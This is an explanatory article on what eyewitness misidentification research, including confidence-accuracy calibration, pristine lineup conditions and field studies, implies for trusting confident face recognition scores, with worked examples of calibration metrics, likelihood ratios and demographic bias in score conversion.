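# What eyewitness misidentification research teaches about trusting confident AI recognitions

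## Eyewitnesses, machine recognizers and the confident false match

Eyewitness misidentification happens when a witness to a crime sincerely identifies an innocent person as the culprit. Face recognition software makes a comparable mistake when it returns the wrong person with a high score. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) describes the case of Jennifer Thompson, who confidently identified Ronald Cotton in court in 1985 as the man who had raped her. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that police in Florida obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon in 2024 after a face search listed him as a possible match for a man on grainy surveillance footage, although he lived more than 300 miles from the scene.

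In both cases somebody acted on a wrong identification as though it were nearly certain. A *confident false match* is a wrong identification that a person makes with high stated confidence or a machine gives a high score. This is a problem for the *overseer*, the person or institution that must decide whether to act on a recognition, such as a detective, a judge or a border agency. The overseer sees the confidence but doesn't know whether the identification is correct. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied when a witness's confidence should be believed. Whether their answer applies to machines is a newer question.

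Mistaken eyewitness identification contributed to about 70 percent of the more than 375 US convictions that later DNA testing overturned, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a handbook for judges. Kothari's *Five Facts About DNA Testing and Wrongful Convictions in 2026* (2026) gives a wider count of over 600 exonerations since 1989 in which DNA testing played a part, but the 70 percent figure applies only to the narrower set. Wrongful convictions also harm people other than the prisoner. Investigators identified the real assailant in 165 of 375 DNA exonerations, and courts convicted those assailants of 154 additional violent crimes, according to the Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States*. Wixted and Wells report that in every misidentification case the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined among the DNA exonerations,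 the mistaken witness was highly confident by the time of the trial.

None of this gives an error rate for eyewitnesses, because the 70 percent is a share of known wrongful convictions. According to one estimate in the National Academies guide, eyewitness identification is used in tens of thousands of US cases a year, most of which leave no DNA to check.

The record of machine misidentifications is shorter and has the same gap. The ACLU of Florida complaint cites 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face recognition results. The true number is surely higher, since one of those arrests, that of Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, became public only in April 2026. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness then picked the same innocent person from a set of photographs. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports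 that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a suit against a detective to go ahead, reasoning that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion.

### The lineup and the mock crime

An eyewitness has to decide whether the face in front of them is one they saw before. People do this easily with friends and colleagues, but much less well with unfamiliar faces. The difficult criminal cases involve a stranger whom the witness typically saw once, often briefly and in poor conditions.

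US police most often test a witness with a photo array, a form of lineup. The witness looks at six photographs, either all together or one at a time. One shows the *suspect*, the person the police believe may have committed the crime. The other five show *fillers*, people whom the police know to be innocent and who resemble the witness's description of the culprit. (British lineups commonly have nine faces.) The purpose is to find out whether the suspect is the culprit.

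The witness can identify the suspect, identify a filler, or reject the lineup by saying that the culprit is not there. Fillers protect an innocent suspect because a witness who guesses in a fair six-person lineup will pick a filler five times out of six. Investigators know which photograph shows the suspect, so they can tell that a filler identification is wrong, and nobody will charge the filler. Wixted and Wells compare a lineup made up only of suspects to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer. They add that filler identifications and rejections are also informative, since each makes it somewhat less likely that the suspect is guilty.

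An identification of the suspect is harder to judge, because in a real investigation a correct recognition looks the same as a serious error. Researchers get round this by staging crimes. In a *mock-crime experiment*, volunteers watch someone snatch a purse or plant a bomb, live or on video, and later see a lineup. Some see a *target-present* lineup, which contains the culprit and, usually, five or seven fillers. The others see a *target-absent* lineup, in which a similar-looking person replaces the culprit. Each volunteer makes a decision and then rates their confidence in it. Because the experimenters know who committed the "crime", they can tell whether each decision was correct.

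| Witness's decision | Target-present lineup | Target-absent lineup |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the suspect | Correct | False identification of an innocent suspect |
| Identifies a filler | Error, and visibly so | Error, and visibly so |
| Rejects the lineup | Error: the culprit escapes | Correct |

A target-absent lineup has no real suspect, so experimenters need a way to count false identifications of an innocent suspect. Some name the culprit's replacement as the innocent suspect and count how often witnesses choose that face. Others count all the choices from the lineup and divide by the number of people in it. If 60 out of 100 witnesses pick someone from a six-person lineup, the estimate is 10 false identifications of an innocent suspect. The division assumes a perfectly fair lineup, so the estimate is too low if an innocent suspect looks more like the culprit than the fillers do.

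*The role of estimator variables in eyewitness identification* (Semmler, Dunn and colleagues, 2018) draws on an experiment that tested recognition without staging a crime. Researchers approached about 1,300 people going about their day and asked each to look at a stranger for about ten seconds. The stranger stood 4 to 15 metres away for some participants and 20 to 50 metres away for others. Each participant then viewed a six-photo lineup and rated their confidence on a 100-point scale. Because the experimenters set the correct answer and controlled the quality of the view, they could test whether a given level of confidence indicates the same accuracy when the view is bad.

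### From a photograph to a score

A *recognizer* is a trained system that outputs who or what an image shows, or whether two images show the same person. The best-studied kind works on faces. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) lists its three steps as detection, feature extraction and comparison.

The software detects a face in the picture, then crops and shrinks it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels, too coarse to show skin pores or individual hairs. A neural network turns this small image into a *vector*, an ordered list of numbers also called a template or an *embedding*. Developers train the network on labelled photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, until pictures of the same person produce vectors that are close together and pictures of different people produce vectors that are far apart, whatever the lighting, pose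 or expression.

The comparison itself is simple. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report on the state of the field, explains that developers keep their exact methods secret but generally measure either the distance between two vectors or the angle between them. With the angle, a natural measure is the cosine: for vectors a and b,

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The result, after whatever rescaling the developer prefers, is the *similarity score*.

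A similarity score is not the probability that two images show the same person. As the ACLU of Florida complaint notes, a score of 93 percent does not mean a 93 percent chance that the candidate is the person in the picture. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, others from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3, and no standard governs what a given value means. Commercial services often call the number a "confidence score", which encourages people to mistake it for a probability.

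To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a *threshold* and treat every pair that scores above it as a match. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025), which tested five commercial cloud services, describes how an accurate system's scores fall into two clusters, a high one for pairs that show the same person and a low one for pairs that show different people. The threshold goes between them. The *false match rate* is the share of different-person pairs that score above the threshold, and the *false non-match rate* is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but misses more true matches. A confident false match is a pair of different people whose score falls well inside the same-person cluster, so no moderate change of threshold will remove it.

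Face recognizers do two jobs. *Verification* compares one image with one other, as when a phone checks its owner's face or a gate checks a traveller against a passport. *Search*, or one-to-many identification, compares a single *probe* image with every face in a database and returns the closest matches, ranked by score. With standardized photographs, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry from a database of 12 million mugshots 99.9 percent of the time. According to the National Academies report, accuracy drops sharply when the pose or lighting is uncontrolled, as is normal in surveillance footage.

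The UK's National Physical Laboratory, NPL (2025), explains in a test report that a search has two settings, the number of candidates to return and the similarity threshold a face must meet to be included. If the person sought is not in the database, no face should meet the threshold and the list should be empty. Police investigators usually search without a threshold, so their systems return the most similar faces whether or not the right one is there, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them match.

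Searching a database that lacks the person sought is like showing a witness a target-absent lineup, except that a search without a similarity threshold always returns a face. A police database also has no fillers, the lineup members whom police already know to be innocent. A witness who guesses will usually pick a filler, which reveals the error, but nothing in a search result shows that the face is the wrong one.

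Some recognizers choose from a fixed list of labels, such as the names of a company's employees, instead of comparing pairs. Such a *classifier* computes a raw number for each label and converts these numbers into percentages that sum to one hundred, usually with the softmax formula. The percentages only divide up the certainty among the names on the list, although an output like "97 percent sure it is Anna" looks like a witness's statement of confidence.

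### An argument from witnesses to machines

Courts have grown wary of confident witnesses. New Jersey tells jurors that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". Wixted and Wells think such statements go too far, and that a witness's confidence at the first, properly run lineup is highly informative. If they are right, applying the same lesson to machines still requires three premises.

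1. Under known conditions, a witness's high confidence is strong evidence that the identification is accurate.
2. This is because confidence follows the strength of the match between the face and the memory, and because witnesses demand a stronger match when they saw the culprit poorly.
3. A recognizer's score behaves in the same way, or engineers can make it do so.

If all three hold, an overseer who knows the conditions can tell in advance when to trust a confident recognition.

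Wixted and Wells call the "known conditions" *pristine*: the lineup contains only one suspect, who does not stand out; the witness is warned that the culprit may be absent; the administrator does not know which person is the suspect; and the witness states their confidence immediately. They do not make the same claim about confidence expressed months later in court, or about lineups that break these rules.

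Semmler and colleagues proposed the shifting-standard explanation. On their account, a witness judges how much more likely a face would be to feel that familiar if it were the culprit's than if it were a stranger's, taking into account how good the view was. A resemblance that would justify certainty after a long look at close range justifies much less confidence after a glimpse across a car park. Witnesses who saw poorly will therefore identify fewer culprits and seldom be very sure, but when they are very sure, they should still be right about as often as other very confident witnesses. The older optimality hypothesis, from the psychologist Kenneth Deffenbacher, predicts that confidence becomes a worse guide to accuracy as viewing conditions deteriorate.

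The argument depends on this explanation as much as on the finding about accuracy. If confident witnesses were usually right for some reason peculiar to human memory or police procedure, their accuracy would imply nothing about software.

The step to machines is also the least secure, because a similarity score measures resemblance, which makes it the counterpart of a witness's feeling of familiarity. According to Semmler and colleagues, a witness's confidence is that feeling corrected for the quality of the view. A comparison of two vectors includes no explicit correction of this kind, and the threshold stays where the operator set it, whether the probe is a passport photograph or a blurred frame from a ceiling camera. Blur does tend to lower the score of a true match, as the National Academies report notes. But an overseer needs to know whether false matches become more common relative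 to true ones among the highest scores as image quality falls.

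## What it means for confidence to predict accuracy

For about twenty years, most psychologists who studied eyewitnesses believed that confidence had little to do with accuracy. Data from some of the experiments behind that belief now support nearly the opposite conclusion, because researchers changed how they measured the relationship. The choice of measure matters just as much for AI recognition, because a system can have an excellent average calibration score and still be wrong 40 percent of the time when it is most confident.

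### The correlation

Early studies used the *point-biserial correlation*, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient for a case where one variable has only two values. Each witness gets a 1 for a correct decision or a 0 for a wrong one, and the researcher correlates these numbers with the confidence ratings. Let M₁ be the average confidence of the correct witnesses, M₀ that of the mistaken ones, s the standard deviation of everyone's confidence, and p the share who were correct. Then

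r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p)).

The result is 0 if correct and mistaken witnesses are equally confident on average, and it approaches 1 as the two groups' confidence ratings separate. According to Wixted and Wells, the first studies, in the late 1970s, generally found values between 0 and .20.

Those studies pooled every kind of decision, including rejections of the lineup. *Choosing, Confidence, and Accuracy*, a meta-analysis by Sporer and colleagues (1995), looked separately at *choosers*, the witnesses who picked someone. Among choosers, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was about .41, conventionally between a medium and a large effect. Choosers are also the witnesses who matter in court, since witnesses don't testify against a person they did not pick. Yet later authors kept citing the meta-analysis as evidence that the relationship was weak, and judges took the same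 view. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Georgia told trial courts to stop inviting jurors to consider a witness's certainty, because of a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation" with accuracy.

The psychologists Peter Juslin, Nils Olsson and Anders Winman pointed out in 1996 that the correlation can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated, meaning that those who say 60 percent are right 60 percent of the time, those who say 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time, and so on. The algebra is short. Under perfect calibration the covariance of confidence and accuracy equals the variance of confidence, so the formula reduces to

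r = s / √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose half the witnesses say they are 60 percent confident, half say 80 percent, and both halves are right exactly as often as they say. Then s is 0.10, p is 0.70, and the correlation is only .22. If instead half say 10 percent and half say 90 percent, and they are also perfectly calibrated, the correlation is .80. It is higher in the second case because the witnesses' chances of being right are more spread out.

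Laboratory experiments tend to keep that spread small, since everybody watches the same video under the same conditions. *Accuracy and Confidence in Person Identification* reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy became strong when researchers varied how well witnesses could see. In *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses*, Olsson and Juslin (2002) found in a meta-analysis that this correlation was only weakly related to calibration. Their own experiments also show that calibration can be poor when the correlation is low, since people who tried to identify a voice were overconfident even when the task was easy.

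A judge knows how confident a witness is and wants to estimate how likely the witness is to be right. The correlation instead compares the average confidence of witnesses already known to be right with that of witnesses already known to be wrong.

### The calibration curve

To estimate accuracy from confidence, a researcher sorts the choosers by how confident they said they were and works out the percentage correct at each level. For confidence level c,

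accuracy(c) = 100 × S_TP / (S_TP + F_TP + F_TA),

where S_TP counts the witnesses at that level who picked the culprit from a target-present lineup, and F_TP and F_TA count those who picked a filler from a target-present or a target-absent lineup. (Many researchers leave out F_TP, which usually changes little.) Plotting these percentages against stated confidence gives the *calibration curve*. Perfectly calibrated witnesses fall on the diagonal.

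Researchers often condense the curve into two numbers. The *calibration index* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of witnesses at each confidence level. *Over/underconfidence* is average confidence minus average accuracy, so overconfidence at some levels can cancel underconfidence at others.

A 2006 experiment by Neil Brewer and Gary Wells shows how much the choice of measure matters. Participants watched a video and then tried to identify a thief and a waiter from it in eight-person lineups. Among those who picked someone, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was .32 for the thief and .36 for the waiter, which a court might well dismiss as weak. But the calibration curve for the same people rises steeply, from 26.6 percent correct among those who were 0 to 20 percent confident to 84.9 percent correct among those who were 90 to 100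 percent confident.

Some researchers still interpret this curve as evidence that witnesses are overconfident, since witnesses who say they are at least 90 percent sure should be right more than 85 percent of the time. Whether that criticism matters to a court depends on which mistakes the curve includes.

### Which mistakes to count

Because the police already know that a filler choice is wrong, a jury only hears from witnesses who picked the suspect. In 2015 the psychologist Laura Mickes therefore proposed plotting *suspect-identification accuracy*, which leaves fillers out:

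suspect-identification accuracy(c) = 100 × S_TP / (S_TP + S_TA),

where S_TA counts identifications of the innocent suspect at confidence c. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, an experiment with mock fingerprint examiners, uses the same measure and identifies it as a positive predictive value, the medical term for the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease.

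Where the experimenters named no innocent suspect, S_TA is the usual estimate, F_TA divided by the lineup size n. Wixted and Wells use this to convert published calibration figures. If a is the proportion correct at some confidence level, the odds of a correct choice are

o = a / (1 − a),

and suspect-identification accuracy is

o / (o + 1/n).

For the most confident choosers in Brewer and Wells's experiment, a is 0.849, so o is about 5.62. With eight people in the lineup, 1/n is 0.125, and the result is 5.62 / 5.745, or 97.8 percent. The same conversion raises the figure for the least confident choosers from 26.6 percent to about 74 percent. The 74 percent is less impressive than it looks, because half the lineups contained the culprit, and at that base rate witnesses who guess at random score 50 percent on this measure.

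Among 1,000 of the most confident choosers, about 849 picked the culprit and 151 picked an innocent person, an accuracy of 84.9 percent. If those 151 errors came from fair target-absent lineups, about 19 were picks of the innocent suspect and the other 132 were picks of fillers. Excluding the filler picks raises accuracy to 97.8 percent, but the witnesses' memories are no better.

So the higher figure suits a court, which wants to know whether the suspect in front of it is guilty, but it overstates how accurately witnesses recognize people. A face search has no fillers to reveal its mistakes, so 84.9 percent is the fairer human figure to compare with its accuracy.

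Wrong choices often don't spread evenly over a lineup, so *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification* instead divides false identifications by the lineup's *functional size*, a measure of how many members were plausible choices. Its two lineups had functional sizes of 3.61 and 4.74. If the eight-person lineups in the example had a functional size of four, suspect-identification accuracy at high confidence would fall from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, nearly doubling the share of identified suspects who are innocent.

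Even so, changing the measure led the field to a very different conclusion. Wixted and Wells obtained the raw data from three of the 30 experiments in the 1995 meta-analysis, in which the correlations averaged .37. Suspect-identification accuracy in those experiments averaged 61.4 percent at the lowest confidence level and 97.0 percent at the highest.

### Separating true matches from false ones

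Researchers use *discriminability* to compare how well two lineup procedures, or two recognizers, tell people apart, because none of the measures above is right for that comparison. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018), in *The new science of eyewitness memory*, explain discriminability with signal detection theory, a general account of decisions made on uncertain evidence.

If many witnesses each view a single photograph, the face will match each witness's memory to some degree. When the photograph shows the culprit, these match strengths form a bell curve. When it shows an innocent person, they form another bell curve, lower on the scale. The curves overlap, so no match strength shows for certain whether the person is the culprit. A witness says yes if the match exceeds a personal standard, called the *criterion*. A warning that the culprit may be absent tends to raise the criterion, which reduces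 both false and correct identifications. Discriminability depends only on how far apart the curves are relative to their width, so moving the criterion doesn't change it.

If both curves have the same width, one number describes the separation. Let H be the share of culprits that witnesses identify and F the share of innocent suspects they identify. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, give two examples. Witnesses with good memories might identify 46 percent of culprits and 3 percent of innocent suspects, for a d′ of 1.8. With weaker memories the figures might be 31 and 7 percent, for a d′ of 1.0.

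The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, plots H against F as the criterion moves from strict to lax. The area under the full curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty person produces a stronger match than a randomly chosen innocent one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Discriminability and the trustworthiness of a confident answer can come apart. With equal bell curves, a match x standard deviations above the average for innocent faces is

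exp(d′x − d′²/2)

times as likely to come from the culprit as from an innocent person. To reach a ratio of 20, a witness with a d′ of 1.8 needs a match of about 2.6, which roughly one culprit in five will produce. A witness with a d′ of 1.0 needs a match of 3.5, and fewer than one culprit in a hundred will produce it. If both witnesses reserve "certain" for a ratio of at least 20, their certainty is worth about the same, although one of them is hardly ever certain. This is the arithmetic behind the shifting-standard explanation of Semmler and colleagues. It works only if the second witness really does raise the standard. If both call a match of 2.6 certain, the ratio for the weaker witness at that point is only about 8.

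### The same measures for machines

Machine-learning researchers use close equivalents of all these measures. A *reliability diagram* is a calibration curve for a model: it sorts the outputs into bins by stated confidence and shows the share correct in each bin. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

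where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N the total. The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any one bin.

AUROC can measure how well a recognizer's similarity scores separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs, or how well its confidence separates its right answers from its errors. Both measures depend only on the order of the values. A model that outputs 99 percent for answers with a 70 percent chance of being right can still have a very high AUROC if its wrong answers get lower numbers than its right ones.

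An overseer who is free to ignore uncertain answers may prefer a *risk-coverage curve*. For a confidence threshold t,

coverage(t) = cases with confidence of at least t / all cases,

risk(t) = errors among those cases / number of those cases.

If confidence is useful, the risk is near zero when the overseer accepts only the most confident answers, and it rises as the overseer lowers the threshold. This risk is the closest machine counterpart to the accuracy of highly confident witnesses, except that it counts every error.

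The table below gives invented results for a recognizer that has named the person in 10,000 photographs. The last column is each bin's gap multiplied by its share of the cases.

| Average confidence in bin | Cases | Share correct | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,000 | 60% | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 5,000 | 81% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 94% | 1 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 100 | 60% | 39 | 0.39 |

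Of the 100 most confident answers, 40 are wrong, and an overseer is most likely to act on these 100 without further checks. The expected calibration error is still only about 1.1 percentage points, which most engineers would be happy with, because these answers make up just 1 percent of the cases and barely affect the average. AUROC isn't much help either, since repairing the top bin completely would raise it only from 0.67 to 0.69. The risk-coverage curve starts at a risk of 40 percent and falls to 8 percent once the overseer also accepts the answers in the 95 percent bin, so it does reveal the problem, though a reader who looked only at the area under the curve would miss it.

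In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge whether two database records describe the same thing, a task much like deciding whether two photographs show the same person. On a set of product listings, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy (the expected calibration error) was only 0.019, but the gap in the worst confidence bin (the maximum calibration error) was 0.93. A gap that large can occur only where the model gave a match a probability close to 1 or close to 0 and was nearly always wrong. That bin may have held just a few pairs, since the researchers split 1,916 test pairs into more than 40 bins. Rescaling the model's outputs lowered the average error to 0.015, but the worst bin was still off by 0.85.

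Rare, highly confident errors are hard to measure, and averaging can hide them. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) sets two requirements for a calibration measure. Researchers must be able to estimate it reliably from a limited sample, and a small value must give assurance to someone who acts on the predictions, such as a doctor following a treatment guideline. A small expected calibration error gives an overseer no such assurance about the highest-confidence bin.

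### From a similarity score to a probability

A similarity score of 93 percent does not mean a 93 percent chance of a match. This is because, as Brown and Russell (2026) point out in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, training makes same-person pairs closer than other pairs but does not constrain the absolute distances.

To find out what 93 means, somebody has to run the software on many pairs for which the answer is known. Suppose that one same-person pair in 200 scores about 93, and one different-person pair in 200,000 does. The score is then 1,000 times as probable if the pictures show the same person. This is the *likelihood ratio*:

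LR(s) = P(score s | same person) / P(score s | different people).

It still isn't the probability of a match. Bayes' rule, which Cohen and colleagues apply to lineups, says that

odds after seeing the score = LR × odds before seeing it.

With even odds beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 makes a match 99.9 percent probable. If the odds beforehand were 1 to 10,000, as they might be for a face pulled out of a large database, the same photographs and score would make a match about 9 percent probable.

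The most common way to make the conversion is logistic regression. An engineer takes pairs with known answers and fits two constants, α and β, in

P(same person | s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β)).

This probability reflects the mix of pairs in the engineer's data. If a share π of them showed the same person, subtracting the corresponding log odds removes that mix and leaves the likelihood ratio:

log LR(s) = αs + β − log(π / (1 − π)).

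Forensic laboratories increasingly report likelihood ratios and leave the court to judge the odds before considering that evidence. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, says that a reported ratio of 1,000 should be accurate in the case at hand, "not just on average". A method of calculating likelihood ratios that was fitted to a mixed population doesn't guarantee this.

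### One conversion for everybody

Geradts, a forensic scientist in the Netherlands, tested eight face recognizers on computer-generated faces, because few collections of surveillance images include many people of known identity from each ethnic group. The set contained 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups, each shown in passport-style photographs, everyday scenes, degraded surveillance stills and simulated video. The recognizers, one of them a commercial system that forensic examiners use, made 689,484 comparisons.

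The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On surveillance stills and video, the recognizers produced false matches two to three times as often as average for people of South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean ancestry, and hardly ever for Europeans. A single conversion from scores to likelihood ratios therefore gave ratios that were too high for some groups and too low for others. Relative to the average group, a reported ratio of 1,000 should have been about 470 for an Indonesian suspect and nearly 2,600 for a Northern European one.

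The standard summary of performance in this field conceals the difference, much as expected calibration error conceals a bad bin. Forensic scientists use the log-likelihood-ratio cost,

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs],

which is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that always gives a ratio of 1. Fitting a separate conversion for each ancestry group did not improve the overall Cllr, so a laboratory that checked nothing else would have had no reason to look further. Nor did better recognizers solve the problem. The newest one had the lowest Cllr on surveillance stills and the largest gap between groups on video.

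Synthetic faces may exaggerate such effects, since image generators make the people in some groups look too much alike. The gap was about half as large with faces from a second generator. Geradts therefore repeated the test on two collections of real photographs, BFW and RFW. In BFW, the most overstated and most understated groups differed by a factor of 6 to 15, depending on the recognizer. In RFW, which has cleaner images, the factor was about 2. White faces had by far the lowest false match rate in both collections.

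Brown and Russell try to correct the conversion of scores to probabilities without recording anybody's ethnicity. Their method, Adaptive Calibration, uses both the score and the midpoint between the two face vectors, which indicates what kind of faces the software is comparing, so the same score can give different probabilities for different kinds of face. For FaceNet, an older recognizer, a single conversion curve overstated the probability of a match for Asian faces in the RFW dataset and understated it for white faces. The adaptive version brought the groups' predicted probabilities closer to their actual match rates.

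The method can reorder pairs, so it can also change how many true matches a system finds. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 on RFW, one variant raised the share of same-person pairs found from 61.7 to 64.9 percent for the recognizer ArcFace R100 and from 70.8 to 72.4 percent for AdaFace, but lowered it from 49.6 to 46.6 percent for MagFace. The more flexible neural-network variant did worse than the raw scores in all three comparisons. An earlier method, which sorts faces into clusters and fits a separate curve to each, beat all the adaptive variants on RFW with ArcFace R100 and MagFace. These corrections are useful, but an overseer would need to test one on a new recognizer before relying on it.

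Even the direction of the error can change between systems. Geradts found that a single conversion slightly understated the evidence for Asian faces in RFW, averaged over six recognizers, whereas Brown and Russell found the evidence overstated for FaceNet, so an adjustment worked out for one system could make another worse. Geradts also tried rescaling each score against a fixed set of 600 other faces. One version halved the gap between groups on synthetic video, but when Geradts used it with a synthetic-data conversion on real surveillance images, 4 to 7 percent of different-person pairs received a ratio that favoured a match.

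The calibration of human confidence may also differ between groups. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?*, showed 202 White and 203 Asian participants videos of thefts by White and Asian men, followed by six-person lineups. White participants' confidence was better calibrated for White faces than for Asian ones, except when they were moderately to highly confident. Some of that difference could come from the lineups, because the target-absent lineups for the two Asian thieves contained fewer plausible alternatives, with functional sizes of 1.55 and 2.36, compared with 3.48 and 4.11 for the White thieves.

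## When a confident eyewitness is usually right

In laboratory experiments, witnesses who pick the suspect from a fair lineup and immediately say they are certain are right about 97 percent of the time on average. Psychologists disagree about how far this holds for witnesses who saw the culprit from far away or for only a few seconds. The disagreement matters for AI too, because the usual explanation for the 97 percent is that witnesses know when they had a poor view and then need a stronger match to feel certain.

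### The five pristine conditions

Wixted and Wells treat a lineup as an experiment. The police hypothesize that the suspect is the culprit, and the witness's choice should test that hypothesis. Each pristine condition removes a reason other than memory that a witness might pick the suspect or sound sure.

Limiting a lineup to one suspect keeps a guess from automatically incriminating somebody. Everyone in the photo lineup from which Jennifer Thompson first picked Ronald Cotton was a suspect, so any choice she made would have incriminated a suspect.

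Fillers protect an innocent suspect only if he does not stand out. If a witness described a thin man with a moustache and only the suspect has a moustache, the other photographs do not protect him. Researchers check for this with *mock witnesses*, people who never saw the crime and who try to pick out the suspect from the description alone. In a fair six-person lineup, they should pick him about one time in six.

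Warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent lets them know that picking nobody can be the right answer, but the warning's effect is easy to undo. Quinlivan and colleagues led some witnesses to believe, before the formal instructions, that the culprit would be in the lineup. The later warning helped little, and these witnesses made more false identifications and were more confident in them.

An administrator who does not know which photograph shows the suspect cannot steer the witness towards it, even by accident, or make an approving remark because the witness chose it. Blind administration also makes the record more complete. In an experiment by Rodriguez and Berry, volunteers running lineups often failed to write down filler choices if they knew who the suspect was, while those who did not know recorded them all.

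Finally, the witness must state their confidence immediately, because confidence can grow later while the memory stays the same. Thompson hesitated for almost five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy", but by the trial she was sure.

The five pristine conditions are all factors that the police control, such as the fairness of the lineup, and none concerns the crime itself. Psychologists call such factors *system variables*. Distance, lighting, the length of the look and the delay before the lineup are *estimator variables*, which nobody can control afterwards. Anyone who says that the pristine conditions are enough to make a confident witness trustworthy is therefore also saying that such a witness can be trusted despite a poor view.

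### Fifteen experiments

Wixted and Wells collected 20 sets of results from experiments in which adults tried to recognize a face from a lineup designed to be fair and rated their confidence within five minutes. Fifteen of these used a scale from 0 to 100, which made it possible to average them. Witnesses who picked the suspect were right 63.7 percent of the time when their confidence was 0 to 20, and 97.1 percent of the time when it was 90 to 100.

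About half the lineups contained the culprit, so the odds of guilt were even beforehand. A low-confidence choice therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by a little under 2, and a high-confidence choice multiplies them by about 33. Across experiments, accuracy ranged from 37.5 to 83.3 percent for unsure witnesses, but only from 94.2 to 99.7 percent for the most confident ones.

That consistency is the best evidence for the claim, but it depends partly on an assumption. Most of the researchers did not report how often witnesses chose each filler, so Wixted and Wells usually had to assume perfectly fair lineups when they estimated false identifications. They also describe an experiment by Colloff, Wade and Strange in which the lineups were fair and highly confident witnesses were right only about 86 percent of the time. Wixted and Wells found no obvious reason for the lower figure.

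### Counting errors in real cases

Volunteers in a laboratory know that their choices won't send anyone to prison. Two police studies tested real witnesses, using lineup administrators who didn't know which person was the suspect, and recorded how confident the witnesses were. In a real case, however, nobody can look up whether the witness was right.

In Hennepin County, Minnesota, Klobuchar, Steblay and Caligiuri studied 206 witnesses who viewed six photographs one at a time. Of the 175 who picked somebody, 96 did so instantly and with absolute certainty. In 70 of these cases the witness already knew the suspect, which makes recognition easy. In the other 26 the suspect was a stranger, and 25 of those witnesses picked the suspect. By guessing, about four would have done so. Witnesses who chose with less certainty picked the suspect about 60 percent of the time.

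The larger Houston study covered 348 lineups that the police department's robbery division ran in 2013, all with suspects who were strangers to the witness. Witnesses rated an identification as "positive", "strong tentative" or "weak tentative". The researchers showed 30 of the lineups to mock witnesses, who picked the suspect 18 percent of the time, close to the 17 percent expected from a fair lineup. When real witnesses were highly confident, they chose a suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times.

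Those 17 visible mistakes make it possible to estimate the invisible ones. In a fair six-person lineup without the culprit, the innocent suspect is just another face, and a mistaken witness is as likely to choose him as any one of the five fillers. For every five mistaken choices of a filler there should be about one mistaken choice of an innocent suspect:

innocent suspects chosen ≈ filler choices / (n − 1) = 17 / 5 = 3.4,

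where n is the size of the lineup. About three of the 72 identified suspects were therefore innocent, and about 96 percent were guilty. A signal-detection model that the researchers fitted to the same data gave about 97 percent.

The division by five depends heavily on the lineup being fair. If innocent suspects attracted twice as many choices as the average filler, the estimate would double to about seven, and accuracy would drop to 91 percent. The mock-witness check covers only resemblance to the description, so it would miss other sources of bias, such as a witness having seen an innocent suspect's photograph on social media. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) tested for such a bias by refitting the model so that innocent suspects could seem more familiar than fillers. The fit did not improve, which is evidence against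 a large bias if the model describes witnesses correctly.

The estimate also assumes that all 17 filler choices came from lineups without the culprit, which makes it too pessimistic. Some must have come from lineups that did contain the culprit, where no innocent suspect was at risk. This error is larger for unsure witnesses. The least confident witnesses in Houston chose 15 suspects and 54 fillers, so the same division would make about 11 of the 15 suspects innocent, an accuracy of less than 30 percent. The model's estimate, which allows for filler choices in both kinds of lineup, was closer to 50 percent.

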